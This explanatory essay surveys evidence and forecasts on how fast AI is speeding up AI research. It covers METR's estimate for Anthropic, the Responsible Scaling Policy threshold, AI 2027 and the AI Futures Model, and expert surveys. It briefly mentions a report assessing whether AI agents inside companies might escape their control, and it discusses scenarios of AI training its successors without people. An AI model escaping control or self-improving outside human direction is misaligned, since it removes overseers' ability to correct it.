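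Suppose writing code has a weight of two thirds in research work, and everything else, such as choosing experiments and reading results, has a weight of one third. If a company uses AI to produce eight times as much code and the rest is unchanged, its research output rises by a factor of 8^(2/3) = 4. By Cotra's square-root rule, four times the labour makes methods improve twice as fast. If methods account for half of all progress, AI's abilities improve 1.5 times as fast. An observer could correctly report that AI had made this company eight, four, two or 1.5 times faster, depending on which of these quantities they measured.

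If code has a weight of only one third, the same eightfold increase in code doubles output, but methods improve only 1.4 times as fast and overall progress is only 1.2 times as fast. This is close to what Redwood Research's guess implies. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone.

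Redwood Research made its guess in April, while METR studied models that Anthropic built up to October. If METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, even the fourfold uplift that many people doubted in spring was probably too low by autumn. By the same arithmetic, a fourfold uplift would make overall progress only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, depending on whether methods account for half or two thirds of progress. But the acceleration is uncertain, and the figure for all developers, 1.4, would require less than a fourfold uplift.

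### Anthropic's threshold

Whether the true figure is slightly above or below two matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling the dangers of more capable models. The policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's work on research rather than more compute or other inputs.

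In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models. The public version described AI's effect on research speed as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, Brinsa reports, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

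METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it by October. None of them can settle this by measurement, because the uncertainty in METR's estimate is far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2. The policy also compares present progress with the fastest earlier rate, which may be higher than the average METR used.

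### People still directed the research

All of these figures describe a company in which people decide what to work on. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The measurements therefore show the effect of partly removing people from the research loop, but can't show how fast the loop would go without people.

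Anthropic's April 2026 trial on supervising stronger models with weaker ones came closer to removing human input entirely. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude's agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, for about $18,000. But the problem had a numerical score, so the agents could make many attempts without anyone judging each one.

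Human judgement is already slowing other work at Anthropic. The company reports that code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, and that employees now have far more ideas than they can pursue. An automated reviewer partly relieves the review bottleneck. A retrospective test showed that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's chatbot.

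The three futures that Anthropic describes differ mainly in what would limit the pace. In the first, the present trend stalls, perhaps because more training can't produce research judgement or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the work but people still set the direction, and the pace depends on how quickly organizations find and clear bottlenecks such as code review. Anthropic thinks this is probably where things are heading, and that a hundred people could then do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI builds its successors alone, and the pace depends on compute and on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods. METR's findings so far fit the second future best, since progress has sped up while people remain in charge of it.

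### Other companies

Much less is public about the pace at other companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but the report assessed whether AI agents inside a company might escape its control, not how much they sped up research. OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research compute used by coding agents grew a hundredfold, which measures how much AI its researchers use. Google has disclosed that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is one improvement among many. An outsider would need a record of each company's unreleased models and their scores to turn either figure into a rate of progress comparable with Anthropic's.

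## Published forecasts and how they have fared

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The AI Futures Project had already published a scenario in which AI would cause a speed-up of nearly this size in spring 2027. Using a later model, also published before METR's estimate, the group had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

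### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how an AI company automates its own research during 2027 and ends the year with a superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat later. The median of such a forecast is later than the most likely year because the forecast has a long tail of late dates.

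A supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), explains the reasoning behind such a short takeoff. It assumes that a company builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 and adds no training compute afterwards, and estimates when AI would pass three further milestones.

- A superhuman coder writes research code 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. On 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 such agents for every human researcher.
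- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research, including choosing and interpreting experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the best human researcher by twice as much as the best is ahead of the company's median researcher.
- An artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, and how many times faster software research would go with the AI available at each milestone. A simulation combines the two estimates.

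| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) | Median date (80% interval) |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
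| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

At five times the speed, the four years of human work in the first gap would take almost ten months. But the speed-up rises towards 25 as the AI improves, and if it rises by a steady percentage, the work would take about five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median is slightly shorter because they allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The median estimates for all three gaps add up to 118 years of human research, which AI would complete in 13 months.

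The estimated speed-ups are mostly judgement calls. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. They based their estimate for the superhuman researcher mainly on AI researchers' answers to questions about hypothetical scenarios. The forecast's intervals are wide because so little is known, with about a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives within three months of the superhuman coder and at least a 10% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

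### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this method with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a single model of both the date and the takeoff, which has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding, and the model estimates when this will happen by extending METR's trend in task length. In the second, AI matches the best human researcher's research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI does all the research.

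Progress in the last stage depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. On the model's median settings, if only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In the earlier AI 2027 forecast, each took about 30% less time. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 13 years at the model's median settings and 19 months at AI 2027's. The doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations, and additional chips and better coding would also speed up progress.

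With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows full automation of coding within one year, and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own probabilities are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60% to a much smaller advance, three years of ordinary progress within one year.

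The new model predicted a superhuman coder in about 2032, while the old one had predicted 2027 or 2028. Corrections to the model caused more of this change than new evidence did. The old version had not properly allowed for improvements getting harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

Within months, the dates moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The length of tasks AI could complete had grown faster than the forecasters expected. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the task length an AI would need to reach to automate coding fully, from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved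 the dates only slightly earlier, but added a method that extends the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers.

METR's assessment had a much larger effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from it that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the probability of that speed-up had been less than 4%. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The whole group now expects one in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

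These dates come from several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027. The AI Futures Model gives February 2027 using only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and a later date if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The trend in researchers' own estimates of their productivity points to mid-2028.

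This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic. METR's range for the acceleration also starts at 1.3. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be below about 1.45 rather than 1.7. Lifland and colleagues published within a week of METR and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

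### Clark's 60%

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast without a formal model in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He gives a chance of about 60% or more that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without people by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027. Estimates of 60% and 30% imply a 30/70, or about 43%, chance that it happens in 2028 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027.

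Clark bases this on the overall pattern in public test results, because each test has its own flaws. On CORE-Bench, for example, where an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, the set of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in sixteen months. Clark concludes that AI can already do much of the engineering in AI development, and perhaps all of it.

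The estimate for 2027 is lower because Clark thinks AI research needs some creative ideas, which AI had not yet produced in a major way. In May 2026 the best examples from mathematics were modest. One team had tried a Gemini model on about 700 of Paul Erdős's problems and got 13 solutions, one of which it considered interesting. AI has since settled several famous open questions, which weakens this reason for expecting a later date but doesn't remove it, because an idea for training a model may need months of experiments, while a proof checker can confirm a mathematical idea at once.

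If AI can't do this by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. Stating this in advance makes the forecast easier to learn from than most, although a chip shortage or a deliberate pause could also cause a miss.

### What groups of experts expect

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) put the most direct question about takeoff to only eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. It asked whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

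METR then asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Better results on day-long tasks would have changed neither group's forecasts much, since many participants already expected them. The surveyed experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters would still doubt it. Because there were so few participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, one or two people could shift a median considerably.

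A rough calculation suggests that the superforecasters' 8% was too low. Growth in ability scores sped up by about 90% in April 2024 and, at Anthropic, by about another 90% after October 2025. If both increases apply to effective compute, Anthropic's present pace is 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.6 times the pace before 2024. This is only weak evidence, because the two figures come from different indices and sets of models. The pace would also have to last for two years.

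*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up coding, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects alone.

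The interviewees disagreed about what would follow. Field (2026) reports in a later summary, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, that 12 of the 21 who clearly addressed the question expected AI to match human AI researchers if companies simply continued to scale it up. But 16 of the 25 expressed doubt at some point that improvements would compound. University researchers were more sceptical than company researchers. The interviewees offered three explanations for this: believers choose to work at the companies, company staff see progress first-hand, and companies have a reason to exaggerate.

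These proportions can't represent the field as a whole. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others by asking participants for recommendations. People who think the topic is a waste of time were probably less likely to accept an hour-long interview about it.

The largest survey to ask about an intelligence explosion avoids some of this bias. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) received answers in 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Each participant saw one of three questions on the subject. AI Impacts gives the text of one, which presents the argument that if AI does nearly all research, the feedback could make technological progress much faster in less than five years, and asks whether this is broadly right. A small majority of those who saw it thought the argument was at least about as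 likely to be right as wrong.

Changes in wording also had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but it didn't give a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, a gap of 69 years makes little sense. Many respondents had apparently not thought about such dates in detail, so their answers are weak evidence about takeoff.

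The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a newer panel of experts, reports that its average expert sees a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of progress. An expert certain that progress would be moderate could also have answered 23% if they expected colleagues to disagree about how to describe it.

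### Forecasts of benchmarks have mostly been too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The table gives some of the results, including two of Todd's own misses.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
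| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | September 2026 |
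| *AI 2027*: annual revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The forecasts clearly tended to underestimate progress, but their errors are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and that Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who forecast the same way would have underestimated progress on most tests at once, so the misses in the table are closer to one large mistake than to six separate ones.

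Forecasts about the wider economy did better. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there has been none. By contrast, Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like" was mostly right in its technical predictions but mostly wrong about politics and culture. The technical predictions that held up include chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents.

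Company leaders have tended to predict progress too early. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026, eight months after that period ended, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, one of the heaviest users of AI. The forecast was too early but right about the direction of change. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months usually takes six to eighteen.

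The share of code is also a poor measure of progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which collects news relevant to such predictions, lists a study in which companies using coding agents produced more code but didn't finish more software, because human review absorbed the gains.

Elon Musk made a larger error. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, he predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025.

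### Forecasts of AI's effect on research

There is much less evidence on forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In spring, Greenblatt estimated that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd converts this into progress about 1.2 times as fast in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* METR's later estimate makes Greenblatt's range look too low, but the range could still be nearly right if AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

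A year earlier, Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for a forecast that would have overestimated progress instead. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes reasons for thinking that AI might complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025. But progress was only somewhat faster than before. The length of tasks that AI could complete doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024.

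Opinions of *AI 2027* have also reversed. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. The shortfall was much larger than this average for the quantity that matters most for takeoff, how much AI speeds up research. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, this speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction had done better. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

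AI improved a great deal in those nine months, but the evidence also got better, since the group had only public information in February and METR's estimate came from inside Anthropic. A forecast of AI's effect on research can look far too fast and later too slow because nobody outside the companies can measure that effect reliably.

### The bet on Olympiad gold

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted to test their views of takeoff before a takeoff happened, so they each forecast whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced models that had reached the gold-medal standard, so Yudkowsky's forecast was the better one.

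Yudkowsky had given the gold medal at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of two. Someone who had trusted both equally should now give Yudkowsky about two thirds of that trust, at least on how soon AI would master competition mathematics. Christiano's forecast was only somewhat worse, because both had thought the gold medal unlikely.

The result is weaker evidence about how fast takeoff will be. Google DeepMind's systems came within one point of gold in 2024, and gold followed a year later. Christiano was wrong about how soon this would happen, but the sequence fits his view of technology, because a slightly weaker version came first.

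### Why a good record on benchmarks says little about takeoff

Epoch AI scored forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive can still make similar short-term forecasts. Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, could agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, because Erdil doubts that higher scores will soon translate into an AI that can do most work. If they predict the same scores, the results can't show which of them is right about human-level AI.

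Forecasters predict benchmarks mostly by extending trends, and they can check dozens of results each year and correct their methods. Extending a trend works as long as whatever produces it stays roughly the same. A fast takeoff would change what produces the trend, because AI would replace the people who did the research behind it. It would also happen only once, so nobody can build up a record of forecasting it. The forecasters who have made and checked the most detailed takeoff forecasts moved their dates by several years, in both directions, within two years. Their current confidence about 2027 therefore deserves less weight, even though their arguments may be good.

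### What to watch in 2027

The fast and gradual views make different predictions about 2027. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within about a year, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in the same period. People who expect a gradual takeoff think bottlenecks will appear first. The table lists observations that would help show which view is right. The figures in its first row assume that Anthropic's index remains usable.

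| Observation in 2027 | If takeoff is fast | If takeoff is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's gain on its index of AI ability | More than 40 points, if the pace doubles again by mid-year | About 15 to 30 points, between the old pace and the present one |
| Share of research that AI leads at Anthropic, 26% in September 2026 | Most of it by mid-year and nearly all by December | Levels off as the hardest tasks remain |
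| Effect of taking people out of a research project | Results improve | Results get worse, because people choose better directions |
| Open-ended research projects lasting a month | AI does better than human researchers | AI does well only where a program can score the results |
| Software efficiency on a fixed set of chips | Improves faster as AI labour grows | Improves no faster, or slows down, despite much more AI labour |

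The share of research that AI leads, the effect of removing people and the month-long projects mainly concern when AI will overtake human researchers. AI could overtake them in 2027 without a fast takeoff following. The gain in ability and the efficiency of software matter more for the speed of takeoff.

A missed forecast would also provide some evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives a 65% chance that AI will replace human AI researchers by the end of 2027, and another gives Clark's 30%. If it doesn't happen, the first will have given that outcome a 35% chance and the second 70%, so the odds should shift by a factor of two towards the second. The Olympiad bet shifted the odds towards Yudkowsky by the same factor, and a shift of that size would leave both views plausible.

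A deliberate slowdown would invalidate most of these tests. According to Field, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. If companies or governments act on it, progress could stay gradual in 2027 even if the research loop would otherwise have led to a fast takeoff.
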